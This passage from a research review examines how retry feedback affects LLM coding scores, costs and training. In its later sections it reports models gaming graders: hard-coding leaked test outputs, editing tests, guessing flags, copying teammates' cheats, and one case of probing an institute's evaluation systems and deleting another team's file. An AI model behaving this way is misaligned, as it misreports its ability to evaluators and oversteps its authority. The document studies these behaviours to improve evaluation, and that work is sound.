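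A revision can also do everything the feedback asks and still fail because it breaks something that worked before. Yen and colleagues tracked GPT-5.2 as it reviewed a podcast under 18 requirements. The number of failed requirements fell from four to three, two and then one. On its last attempt, the model fixed the remaining failure, a damaging generalisation it had not flagged. But it also proposed rewrites for content it should have passed to someone else, which broke a requirement that the two previous attempts had met. The run failed with 17 of 18 requirements met.

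This happened mostly on AdvancedIF and CLBench, where an answer has to meet many separate requirements, and less on the coding benchmarks. Functions as short as those in MBPP Pro contain little else for a revision to break, so the problem could be more common in larger programs. Trace2Eval reports task-level results for 18 of its 19 combinations, and about a fifth of the projects scored lower after the guided revision than before, even though the instructions listed working features to preserve. Some of these drops are probably noise in the judge's scores.

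Larger projects also have more parts that a revision can leave broken. MiniMax-M3 had built an online shop without several of the server functions it needed. After the critique, it added functions for products, group purchases, carts and orders, and these worked when tested directly. But the browser pages still sent requests that didn't match the new functions, so navigation and data retrieval kept failing, and the score for running code stayed at 1 out of 2.

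When a program passes nine tests out of ten, the model may replace it with a worse one on the next attempt. Stopping at the first success doesn't prevent this, because the program hasn't passed every test. If the prompt shows only the latest attempt, the model can no longer see the better program. Keeping the full history in the prompt gives the model a chance to go back to it.

### When the gains come

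Two models can reach the same score at very different speeds, which matters if users will allow only one or two retries. Yen and colleagues describe the pace with two ratios:

early-gain share = (Seq@2 − Seq@1) / (Seq@5 − Seq@1)

last-gain share = (Seq@5 − Seq@4) / (Seq@5 − Seq@1)

The table shows the percentage of CLBench domain-knowledge tasks solved with an informed critic, the early-gain share, and the last-gain share. The early-gain share is the fraction of the total improvement that comes from the first retry, and the last-gain share is the fraction that comes from the final retry. Both are undefined for a model that doesn't improve.

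| Model | Seq@1 | Seq@2 | Seq@4 | Seq@5 | Early-gain share | Last-gain share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7 | 16.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 3.3 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

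Gemini 3 Flash leads after one retry but is last after five attempts. The numbers are small, though. There were 30 tasks, and Gemini's 0.86 means six of its seven extra successes came on the first retry. The critics also differed between models, so the table doesn't compare the models under equal conditions.

A model can have a high early-gain share even if later feedback is just as useful, because each successful repair leaves fewer failures to fix. If a model repaired 16 percent of its remaining failures on every retry, it would fix half of its initial failures in four retries and have an early-gain share of 0.32. That is almost exactly Opus 4.7's result, so its first retry was about as effective as its average retry.

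The same ratios can be calculated for the ABAP study, which has far more runs and allows five retries. The early-gain share is 0.39 for GPT-5, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B. For Llama 3.3 70B it is 0, because its first retry solved nothing. The order of SAP's checks may be part of the reason. A syntax error hides every problem that the unit tests would reveal, so a program with faults at both stages needs at least two rounds of feedback. Llama still made 19 percent of its total gain in the fifth round, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5, so it would probably improve further with more rounds.

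### Summarising the history

Each retry makes the prompt longer, so scaffolds sometimes replace the earlier attempts with a summary. Yen and colleagues compared paired runs that differed only in whether the prompt included the full history or a summary of it. Both versions kept the latest feedback. The table shows how switching to a summary changed the success rate.

| Benchmark | Pairs of runs on the same task | Change in points |
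| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP Pro | 800 | +1.8 |
| HumanEval Pro | 800 | +0.5 |
| AdvancedIF | 200 | −0.5 |
| CLBench domain knowledge | 180 | −6.1 |
| ResearchRubrics | 180 | −7.2 |
| HealthBench | 360 | −14.4 |

The summary made almost no difference on coding tasks. A short program is easy to write again, and the latest test failure contains most of the information the model needs. A summary also removes the program text that models tend to copy, which may make up for the other information it leaves out.

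On HealthBench, success fell by 14 points. Many parts of a long written answer already satisfy the grader, and a model given only a summary has to reconstruct them while fixing the rest. This can't be the whole explanation, because AdvancedIF answers also have to meet several requirements, and success there barely fell.

The evidence is limited, despite the number of pairs. The HealthBench figure comes from two models on 60 tasks, and Yen and colleagues give no intervals for any of these changes. The coding runs included the tasks with missing function names and, unlike the main coding comparisons, used a temperature of 0. All their coding tasks were short functions. In a large project, a model can't easily rewrite its earlier work from memory, so a summary could do as much harm as it did on HealthBench unless the files themselves remain available, as they did in Trace2Eval.

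## Retrying compared with fresh attempts at the same cost

A long history of attempts costs money even when it doesn't help the model. Language model companies charge for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, and they charge more for each token the model writes. For a fresh attempt, the user pays for the task description and one new program. For a retry, the user also pays for the earlier programs and feedback included in the prompt. Five attempts with feedback therefore cost more than five fresh ones if none of them succeeds. But the loop stops at the first success, so feedback that brings success sooner saves the cost of the remaining attempts.

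### A token-cost example

Suppose a task description takes 400 tokens, each program takes 300 and each piece of feedback takes 100, and an output token costs five times as much as a prompt token. Measured in prompt tokens, a fresh attempt costs 400 + 5 × 300 = 1,900. Each failure adds 400 tokens to the next prompt, so the second attempt with feedback costs 2,300 and the fifth costs 3,500. A first attempt and four retries cost 13,500 in total, compared with 9,500 for five fresh attempts.

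But few runs need all five attempts. The table assumes that a fresh attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time on every task and that both protocols stop at the first success.

| Protocol | Tasks solved within five attempts | Average cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh attempts | 83.2% | 5,269 |
| Retries that succeed 30% of the time | 83.2% | 6,737 |
| Retries that succeed 50% of the time | 95.6% | 5,304 |

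If the feedback is useless, retrying costs 28 percent more than making fresh attempts and solves the same share of tasks. If the feedback raises the success rate of each retry to 50 percent, the two methods cost nearly the same and retrying solves 12 percentage points more of the tasks.

Nine fresh attempts would catch up with the retries, solving 96.0 percent of the tasks at an average cost of 6,078, only 15 percent more than the retries cost. On a real benchmark, where some tasks are much harder than others, the share solved by fresh attempts levels off and may never match the retries, however many attempts are made.

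The extra cost of retrying also depends on the lengths of the reasoning, programs and feedback. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each program and the scaffold keeps only the programs, the fifth attempt with feedback costs just 6 percent more than a fresh one. In a large project with long files and logs, the history can make up most of the cost. A scaffold can limit the history by showing the model only the latest program and its feedback, as *MURPHY* does in its evaluation.

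Yen and colleagues recorded the actual charges for their four coding models, with test-detail feedback. They counted the cost of each run up to its first success under both protocols. Five fresh attempts cost about a third of a cent per run on MBPP Pro and just under a cent on HumanEval Pro. The table shows the retry protocol's cost relative to fresh attempts, with 95 percent intervals.

| Benchmark | Up to three attempts | Up to four attempts |
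| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP Pro | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.08) | 1.06 (0.90 to 1.26) |
| HumanEval Pro | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.91) | 0.92 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Five fresh attempts thus cost about as much as three or four attempts with feedback. The cost of retrying relative to fresh attempts was lower on HumanEval Pro, probably because fresh attempts there rarely succeed and most runs use all five.

These ratios come from dollar totals across the four models, so the most expensive model affects them most. A model that seldom repairs its programs would have a worse ratio. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, which gained almost nothing from binary feedback, the same result would probably cost more, as in the second row of the first table.

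### Sceptical results from 2023 and 2024

Early studies that accounted for the extra computation found little advantage in retrying. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark that ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems. The model first wrote several independent programs. If none passed, it received each one with its error message, explained the fault and wrote one or more repairs, in a single round. The study compared this method with generating the same total number of programs from scratch.

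For GPT-4 on APPS, the result depended on how the budget was split between first programs and repairs. Ten first programs with one repair each, up to 20 programs in all, had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs each, the pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues conclude that variety among the first programs matters most, because it raises the chance that one of them is close enough to correct to be repaired. Even the best split for GPT-4 gained only 8 percent in relative terms, which would be four points on a pass rate of 50 percent.

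Counting programs is a crude measure of compute. It leaves out the explanations, which makes repair look better, but it also includes repairs the scaffold never requests because a first program has passed, which makes repair look worse. When Olausson and colleagues counted the tokens the model wrote instead, the overall pattern was the same. Repair looked somewhat less useful when the scaffold worked on one program at a time, as a person using a chatbot might. Neither count includes the compute used to read the longer prompts.

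They traced the weak results to the model's explanations of its own mistakes. On HumanEval, 9.1 percent of Code Llama's repairs passed when it wrote its own explanations, 20.1 percent when GPT-3.5 wrote them, and 39.3 percent when GPT-4 did. With the better explanations, repair did better than fresh attempts at every budget. But the budgets don't reflect GPT-4's higher price, and GPT-4 could solve most of HumanEval itself, so its explanations may have contained part of the solution.

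A small experiment with people supports the same conclusion. Sixteen participants, nearly all graduate students, explained what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. The repairs passed 33.3 percent of the time when GPT-4 used its own explanations and 52.6 percent of the time when it used the participants' explanations. On the competition problems, the rates were 3.7 and 14.7 percent, but there were only three such problems.

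GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants. In one task, a program had to name the election candidate with more votes than any other. GPT-4's program wrongly required the winner to have more than half of all votes. In its explanation, GPT-4 wrote that the program should also accept exactly half, which would not fix the mistake.

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year later on CodeContests, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Each condition allowed three programs and one submission. In the fresh condition, the model wrote three independent programs, and one was chosen for submission using the visible tests. In the retry condition, the model wrote up to three programs in sequence. The table compares the percentage of problems solved by retrying, with and without reasoning prompts, to the percentage solved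 by fresh attempts.

| Model | Fresh | Retries | Fresh with reasoning prompts | Retries with reasoning prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9 | 35.4 | 31.8 | 40.1 |

Without reasoning prompts, retrying helped the Llama models a little and hurt GPT-4o. In a larger set of runs with Llama models at a higher temperature, retrying usually added less than two points and sometimes lowered the score.

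With reasoning prompts in both conditions, retrying did better than fresh attempts for all three models, by 8.3 points for the largest model. This suggests that part of the problem in 2024 was that models didn't reason about the feedback unless prompted to. The lead is somewhat uncertain, because Zheng and colleagues picked the best prompts for each model and counted programs rather than tokens.

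They also varied the number of attempts per run. With ten submissions per problem, Llama 3.1 70B kept improving as that number rose. But when they fixed the total at 100 programs, three attempts per run worked best, and longer runs wasted some of the programs. Zheng and colleagues attribute such losses to reduced variety, since programs within a run tend to be similar.

### Cost frontiers and gains from feedback

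The more recent comparison by Yen and colleagues is much more favourable to retrying, but its main cost results don't involve coding. They plotted separate curves for fresh attempts and retries, showing the highest success rate any model reached at each average cost per task, with a limit of one to five attempts. They call each curve a cost frontier. They did this for seven models on AdvancedIF, the instruction-following benchmark, and six models on the domain-knowledge tasks of CLBench. On both, retries generally reached a higher success rate for the same money.

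The difference was largest on CLBench. No model solved more than about 14 percent of the 28 tasks with five fresh attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 went from 7 percent with fresh attempts to 50 percent with feedback. The CLBench costs include only the model that answers, not the critic, which knew the grading criteria, so retrying with feedback costs more than the plot shows. Including the critic is unlikely to reverse the result for Opus, because it solved only two tasks in five fresh attempts.

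Yen and colleagues then asked whether models that gain a lot from extra fresh attempts also gain a lot from feedback. For each combination of model and benchmark, they calculated

gain from fresh attempts = Pass@5 − Pass@1

gain from feedback = Seq@5 − Seq@1

Across 26 combinations, again excluding coding, the rank correlation between the two gains was −0.08. The final scores, Pass@5 and Seq@5, correlated at 0.68, largely because both include the first attempt.

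The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. Fresh attempts brought no gain in 11 of the 26 combinations, which leaves little variation to correlate. On AdvancedIF, all seven models reached at least 93 percent with feedback, so their gains mostly measure how much the first attempt left unsolved.

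Even so, how much a model gained from fresh attempts on these benchmarks was a poor predictor of how much it gained from feedback. A model's response to feedback seems to depend on something that repeated sampling doesn't measure, possibly the model's training.

### Training on execution feedback

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, tested this by training Llama models inside a retry loop. Their method works as follows:

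1. The model receives a problem from the CodeContests training set and writes a program.
2. The scaffold runs the program on the visible tests. If it fails, the scaffold adds the results to the conversation and asks for another program, up to three in total.
3. Once a program passes the visible tests, or the model has used its third attempt, hidden tests also check the last program. The reward is 1 if it passes all visible and hidden tests and −1 otherwise. Any answer without valid code costs an additional 0.2.
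4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights to make answers more likely if they led to a higher reward than expected. Another penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The hidden tests keep the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

The table shows the percentage of CodeContests test problems solved with a budget of three programs, written either as fresh attempts or in a retry run. Training and test problems were separate.

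| Model | Fresh attempts | Retries | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 9.7 | 16.0 | +6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after training | 30.3 | 40.1 | +9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 | −1.0 |

Before training, retrying made almost no difference to either Llama model. After training, retrying was clearly better than fresh attempts, although part of the change for the 8B model came from a lower score on fresh attempts.

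GPT-4o scored one point lower with retries than with fresh attempts here, and 4.5 points lower in Zheng and colleagues' study, which used the same model version, benchmark and budget. Differences of a few points can evidently come from the prompts or from chance.

The larger model could have improved only because it had practised contest problems. To check, Gehring and colleagues trained the same models with the same algorithm on single attempts without feedback. The 70B model's retry score rose from 27.5 percent to 32.9 percent with single-attempt training and to 40.1 percent with feedback training. The 8B model's score rose from 10.5 percent to 10.9 percent with single-attempt training and to 16.0 percent with feedback training. Practice on the problems therefore explains less than half of the 70B model's improvement and almost none of the 8B model's. Training in the retry loop without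 showing the models the test results also worked significantly worse than training with feedback.

The type of training mattered too. When Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model on successful retry runs, its score on the test problems stayed almost the same, at 27.2 percent. Adding examples of such runs to the prompt lowered the score to 20.3 percent.

Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the content of the feedback by replacing it with test results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models repaired far fewer programs, and the drop in performance grew with the number of attempts. But the drop was small when a problem counted as solved if any of ten runs succeeded. The trained models had learned both to act on the feedback and to write more varied programs, which sometimes succeed without useful feedback. The untrained models often submitted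 the same program again, much as Qwen3 Coder Flash did.

The improvement carried over only partly to easier benchmarks. On HumanEval+, the 70B model's scores rose by 5.4 points for both fresh attempts and retries, so retrying kept its 1.8-point lead. On MBPP+, the lead grew from 3.3 to 4.6 points. The 8B model's lead from retrying grew on both benchmarks.

Training also changed the best way to use a fixed number of programs. The untrained 8B model generally did best with independent programs, while both trained models did best with up to five attempts per run and gained nothing further from ten. But when the 70B model could generate 100 programs and submit ten, training raised its score by only about four points, from 50.3 to 54.5 percent, which suggests that many attempts can largely compensate for a model's weak use of feedback.

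### μCode and MURPHY

Jain and colleagues train models on feedback without reinforcement learning. Their method, μCode, relies on the fact that a program's correctness doesn't depend on what the model wrote before it, so a model can recover from any failure in one step. In each round, the model attempts the 374 training problems of MBPP with feedback, and a second model learns to score the programs. The training software then finds the highest-scoring program for each problem and fine-tunes the first model to produce it from every point in every run on that problem. This trains the model to follow a failed program and its error message with a good program.

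The table shows the percentage of problems solved in up to three attempts with μCode, with no extra training, and with fine-tuning on the model's own successful retry runs.

| Model | Training | MBPP | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | none | 38.9 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | successful runs | 36.7 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | μCode | 37.9 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 58.9 | 60.4 |
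| Llama 3.1 8B | successful runs | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | μCode | 62.3 | 57.9 |

μCode improved two of the four results and lowered the other two. The 2.5-point drop on HumanEval is only four problems, so it may be chance.

Jain and colleagues got higher scores by having the model write five programs at each step and using the visible tests and the learned scorer to choose one. With this search, the 8B model reached 68.8 percent on MBPP after μCode training and 68.1 percent without it, so most of the gain came from the search. A run with the search could include 15 programs, while their single-attempt baseline had one, so their results don't show whether retries beat fresh attempts that use the same amount of computation.

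*MURPHY* addresses the different problem of how to reward a failed program that leads to a good one. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In MURPHY, each failed program and its feedback become a new prompt, from which the model writes a group of revisions. The revisions' scores then count toward the failed program's reward. In the version used for the main results, a program receives the best score that it or any of its revisions achieved.

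Suppose one initial program passes 20 percent of the tests and another passes 50 percent. If a revision of the first passes every test and no revision of the second scores above 50 percent, the first program gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0.5. Training then favours the program that was worse at first but easier to repair.

The MURPHY experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,000 problems each. MURPHY beat the strongest earlier methods for training on feedback by up to 6 points. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, the 4B model gained 4.4 points on medium problems and 4.2 on hard ones with up to five attempts. The baselines included μCode and a version of GRPO that gives every program in a run the same final reward, so the way training assigns credit seems to matter as well as the feedback itself. These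 experiments compare training methods with the same number of attempts, and they don't measure the cost of retrying against fresh attempts.

### What training can explain about commercial models

Gehring and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence that training affects how well a model uses feedback, because it compares the same model before and after training. It also weakens the earlier evidence against retrying. In 2024, retrying at a fixed budget barely helped Llama 3.1 70B, but it helped more after a few thousand training updates.

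Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 Coder Flash differ in some of the same ways as the trained and untrained Llama models, including how much they gain from feedback and how often they repeat a program. Sonnet may have had more training on feedback, but Sonnet and Qwen come from different companies and probably differ in many other ways that could produce the same pattern.

A large gain from retrying also does not show that a model was trained in a retry loop. In Gehring and colleagues' control, training on single attempts raised the 70B model's retry advantage from 1.6 to 5.6 points, although the model saw no feedback during that training. The 8B model's test score showed no such effect, so whether training on single attempts helps with revision may depend on a model's general ability. A developer could separate these explanations by training two copies of one commercial model, one with feedback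 and one without, and comparing them at the same cost. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

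## How feedback can raise a score without more ability

A model's score can rise over several attempts even if the model doesn't solve more tasks in the intended way. Feedback can reveal the tests that decide the grade, rule out wrong guesses, or supply something that the task left out by mistake. A model that keeps failing may also start to exploit the grading.

### Leaked tests

Suppose eight hidden tests decide whether a function passes, and after each failure the scaffold shows the model two failed tests with their expected outputs. The model can add those two outputs to its program as special cases. The next program passes these two tests and fails others, so the scaffold reveals two more. After four failures the model has seen all eight tests, and its fifth program can be a lookup table of the eight inputs and their expected outputs. That program passes all eight tests but is useless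 for any other input.

Yen and colleagues' coding runs have the same limits. At worst, two failures could expose all three tests for an MBPP problem, though repeated failures on the same two tests would not reveal the third. Yen and colleagues do not report running the passing programs on new tests, so some of the 13 to 56 points that test details added over binary feedback could come from hard-coded answers.

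In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured how far a visible score can differ from real performance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a script to sort census records into two classes. The models received 600 training examples and 200 public test examples, all with answers, while another 200 examples stayed private. After each round, a simulated user reported the score on the public examples and asked for a better one. In all ten runs the public score reached 100 percent, while accuracy on the private examples averaged about 81 percent. The scripts had used the public answers as a shortcut, starting on average in round 1.4 for GPT-5.4 and round 3.6 for Opus.

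The answers in this experiment were in a file from the start, so the feedback didn't leak them. But the public score alone would have misled a user in the same way a lookup table would.

The remedy is to grade on hidden tests, which never appear in the feedback, as Jain and colleagues and Gehring and colleagues do. An evaluator can also compare pass rates on the visible and hidden tests, since a program that passes only the visible ones may have been fitted to the feedback. The evaluator must not use the hidden test results to prompt another attempt, because even telling the model that it failed gives it some information.

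### Guessing by elimination

The information in a bare verdict depends on the number of possible answers. With four possible answers, a model that guesses at random and never repeats a rejected answer will succeed within three guesses 75 percent of the time. Three independent random guesses would succeed 1 − 0.75³, or 57.8 percent, of the time. Seq@3 would therefore exceed Pass@3 by about 17 points for a model with no knowledge of the subject.

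An evaluator can correct for guessing. If the model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and has a 75 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly within three attempts, its expected score is s + 0.75(1 − s). A score of 80 percent then corresponds to knowing 20 percent of the answers.

Although a program has many possible versions, elimination can still work on tests with yes-or-no outputs. Eight such tests have 256 possible combinations of answers. A model that knows the inputs but is told only whether it passed all eight tests may need 256 attempts to find the right combination. If it is told how many tests it passed, it can change one answer at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and finish within nine attempts. A graded score can therefore help a model make honest revisions, but it also makes guessing much faster.

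The same problem could arise in capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, the flag. With unlimited submissions, a model could find a four-digit flag by trying all 10,000 codes. A random string of 16 hexadecimal characters has about 18 billion billion possibilities, so a million guesses would almost certainly fail.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched the logs of its own evaluations for signs of cheating. On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI found that every model had tried to guess the flag on at least one task, typically by combining words or clues from the challenge text. Some models guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. These results don't show what effect unlimited submissions would have on a benchmark with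 shorter or more predictable flags, and there seems to be no published comparison of the same challenges with and without a submission limit.

Long random flags remove most of the risk that a model succeeds by guessing. If a task must have a small set of possible answers, the evaluator can limit the number of submissions and report the score that guessing alone would reach within that limit.

### Defective tasks

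Feedback can also make it possible to solve a task that was impossible as written. Yen and colleagues dropped 15 coding tasks that a model can pass only by guessing a function's name or reading it in the feedback, as Sonnet 4.6 did on the bank-account task.

Ten of the 15 tasks come from HumanEval Pro. Seven of these give a function header that doesn't match the tests, and the other three leave out the definition of the main function. Yen and colleagues found the faults by comparing the function names in the tests with those in the prompt, and note that this method would miss other kinds of defect.

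A few such tasks can distort a comparison considerably. On the 40 sound HumanEval Pro tasks, Sonnet scored 35.8 points higher with test details than with binary feedback. If the ten defective tasks had stayed in, and Sonnet had solved all of them with test details and none with binary feedback, the scores would have been 98.0 and 49.3 percent. The missing names in those ten tasks would have widened the difference by about 13 points, to 48.7.

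A program that passes after this kind of feedback may be a good solution, unlike a lookup table. Sonnet's logic on the bank-account task was right the first time, so its first score was too low and its second was accurate. However, the improvement isn't evidence that Sonnet can debug. Renaming a function after an error message takes some skill (Qwen3 Coder Flash never managed it), but it isn't the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

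The best remedy is to add the missing name to the prompt and rerun every condition. Dropping the task, as Yen and colleagues did, also works but makes a small benchmark smaller. A prompt may be missing a name if nearly every model fails the task at first and then passes after seeing a single error message.

Some defects are worse because they make it impossible for any legitimate program to pass. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model kept looking for another way to succeed, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

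### Reward hacking under repeated attempts

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. In CAISI's overview of its log search, Hamin and Edelman (2025) divide cheating in evaluations into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, for example by finding a published solution online. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling a check that its program would fail.

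CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it keeps the score from measuring what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that the solution was unwelcome. By this standard, a lookup table built from the feedback is cheating even if the prompt didn't forbid it.

Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's logs, occurring in at least 0.3 percent of runs on Cybench, 0.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified (a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software), and 4.8 percent on an internal benchmark of known security flaws. The true rates may be higher because the search tool can miss cases. Attempts were much more common than successes. For instance, several models edited the test files on SWE-bench, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the files before grading.

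CAISI's figures come from ordinary agent runs, so they don't show whether a second or third submission makes cheating more likely. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this more directly. It altered the unit tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task description, either by changing one expected output or by adding a test that conflicts with another. The instructions told the model to follow the description and to stop if the tests were flawed. A model could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, so the pass rate serves as a cheating rate.

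Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent. On the version with conflicting tests, it raised the cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. The simpler explanation is that more submissions give a model more chances to cheat. These explanations are hard to separate without also testing retries without feedback.

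The two increases can't be subtracted from each other, because most real tasks have an honest solution. But some of the three-point gain may come from cheating. Zhong and colleagues read some of the passing runs that an automatic monitor had flagged on the original benchmarks, and most of those runs had passed by cheating.

The wording of the request for another attempt also matters. Chen, Lau and colleagues followed their census experiment with 34 machine-learning tasks and 13 models, in runs of up to 30 rounds. They classified 403 of 1,326 runs as exploiting the public answers (their conclusion gives 462). On three of the tasks, they also varied the simulated user's tone, with 12 runs for each tone. By round five, 3 of the 12 runs had exploited the answers when the user politely asked for another improvement, 9 when the user demanded a clear jump in the score, and 5 when the user was abusive.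 Harsher messages therefore didn't consistently lead to more exploitation, and differences of a few runs could be chance.

Telling the model not to cheat greatly reduces cheating. On the same three tasks, the model exploited the answers in all 12 runs under the standard prompt, in 9 when the prompt described the public examples as a held-out test set, and in 1 when the prompt explicitly forbade using their answers. This gives some support to the warning against hard-coding in Yen and colleagues' feedback, although a model may respond differently to a file of answers than to two failed tests.

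Zhong and colleagues found that prompts mattered just as much. On LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated in more than 85 percent of cases when the prompt asked for a function that met the description and told it not to modify the tests. It cheated in 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests, though o3 still cheated in 33 percent with that prompt. These results are a reason to be careful with Aider's instruction that the tests are correct.

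A retry loop can also let the model end the run and flag a problem for a human. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, this option reduced cheating from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Most retry protocols lack such an option, so a model that recognises a faulty test can only use its remaining attempts to submit more programs.

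How much cheating inflates a score also depends on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate in the test, 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker doesn't measure how much cheating inflates coding scores or what effect retries have. Its definition of cheating also covers agents that overstep their authority, such as one that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was using.

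It is unclear whether stronger models cheat more. Chen, Lau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between a model's performance on the private examples and its rate of exploitation after five rounds. UK AISI found no clear trend with ability in its hacking evaluations. Every model it tested attempted to cheat at least sometimes, and it attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them. Gray Swan's results fit that view, since some of the strongest current models have the lowest rates of cheating.

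Evaluators therefore have to check how a model passed. Asking the model isn't enough, because in UK AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Automatic monitors do better but miss a lot on large projects. Those Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. UK AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. This is slow, and retries add to the work because each run contains several submissions.

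### Rejected cheats in the history

If the scaffold catches a program that cheats, marks the attempt as failed and asks for another, the rejected program stays in the history as an example of how to get past the tests.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a similar situation with teams of coding agents. Each agent worked on an ImpossibleBench problem with one faulty test and could read a record of its teammates' submissions. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to report a task that couldn't be completed as specified. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which broke the rule 7 percent of the time when working alone. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too.

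Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the teammate who submitted it.

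Vaid offers two explanations. An agent may take an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and any cheat, accepted or not, shows the agent a method that works. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which permission can't explain, so seeing the method must matter too. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that models copy earlier programs largely regardless of their scores.

The results apply only partly to a retry loop, because its history contains the model's own attempts. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier work, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. Vaid didn't test the case that matters most for retries, where the agent's own cheat is marked as rejected.

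Two other results are relevant to retries even when nobody has cheated yet. Among agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The history in a retry loop is also a list of failures. A single sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. An evaluator who explains the grading in a retry prompt should probably also mention the hidden tests.

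Not every model behaves this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading. In a retry loop, the scaffold can easily delete the cheating program, return to the last honest attempt and count the cheat as a used attempt. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would at least remove the cheat from the prompt.

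### When developers see the same tests

A good objection to treating test details as a leak is that developers see failing tests all day, and a model that works for them will too. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents full access to the tests for this reason. Withholding the details could make an evaluation less realistic and its score too low. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests on SWE-bench, cheating fell almost to zero, but the pass rate on the original tasks also fell. Read-only access restored that pass rate and prevented the model from editing the tests, though the model could still write special cases for them.

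The objection holds when the person using the model would have the same tests before the program exists. Someone translating an old C++ program into Python has such tests, because the old program supplies the correct output for any input. A developer fixing a bug in a project with an established test suite has them too. For these users, test-detail feedback is realistic, and binary feedback gives the model less information than it would have in practice.

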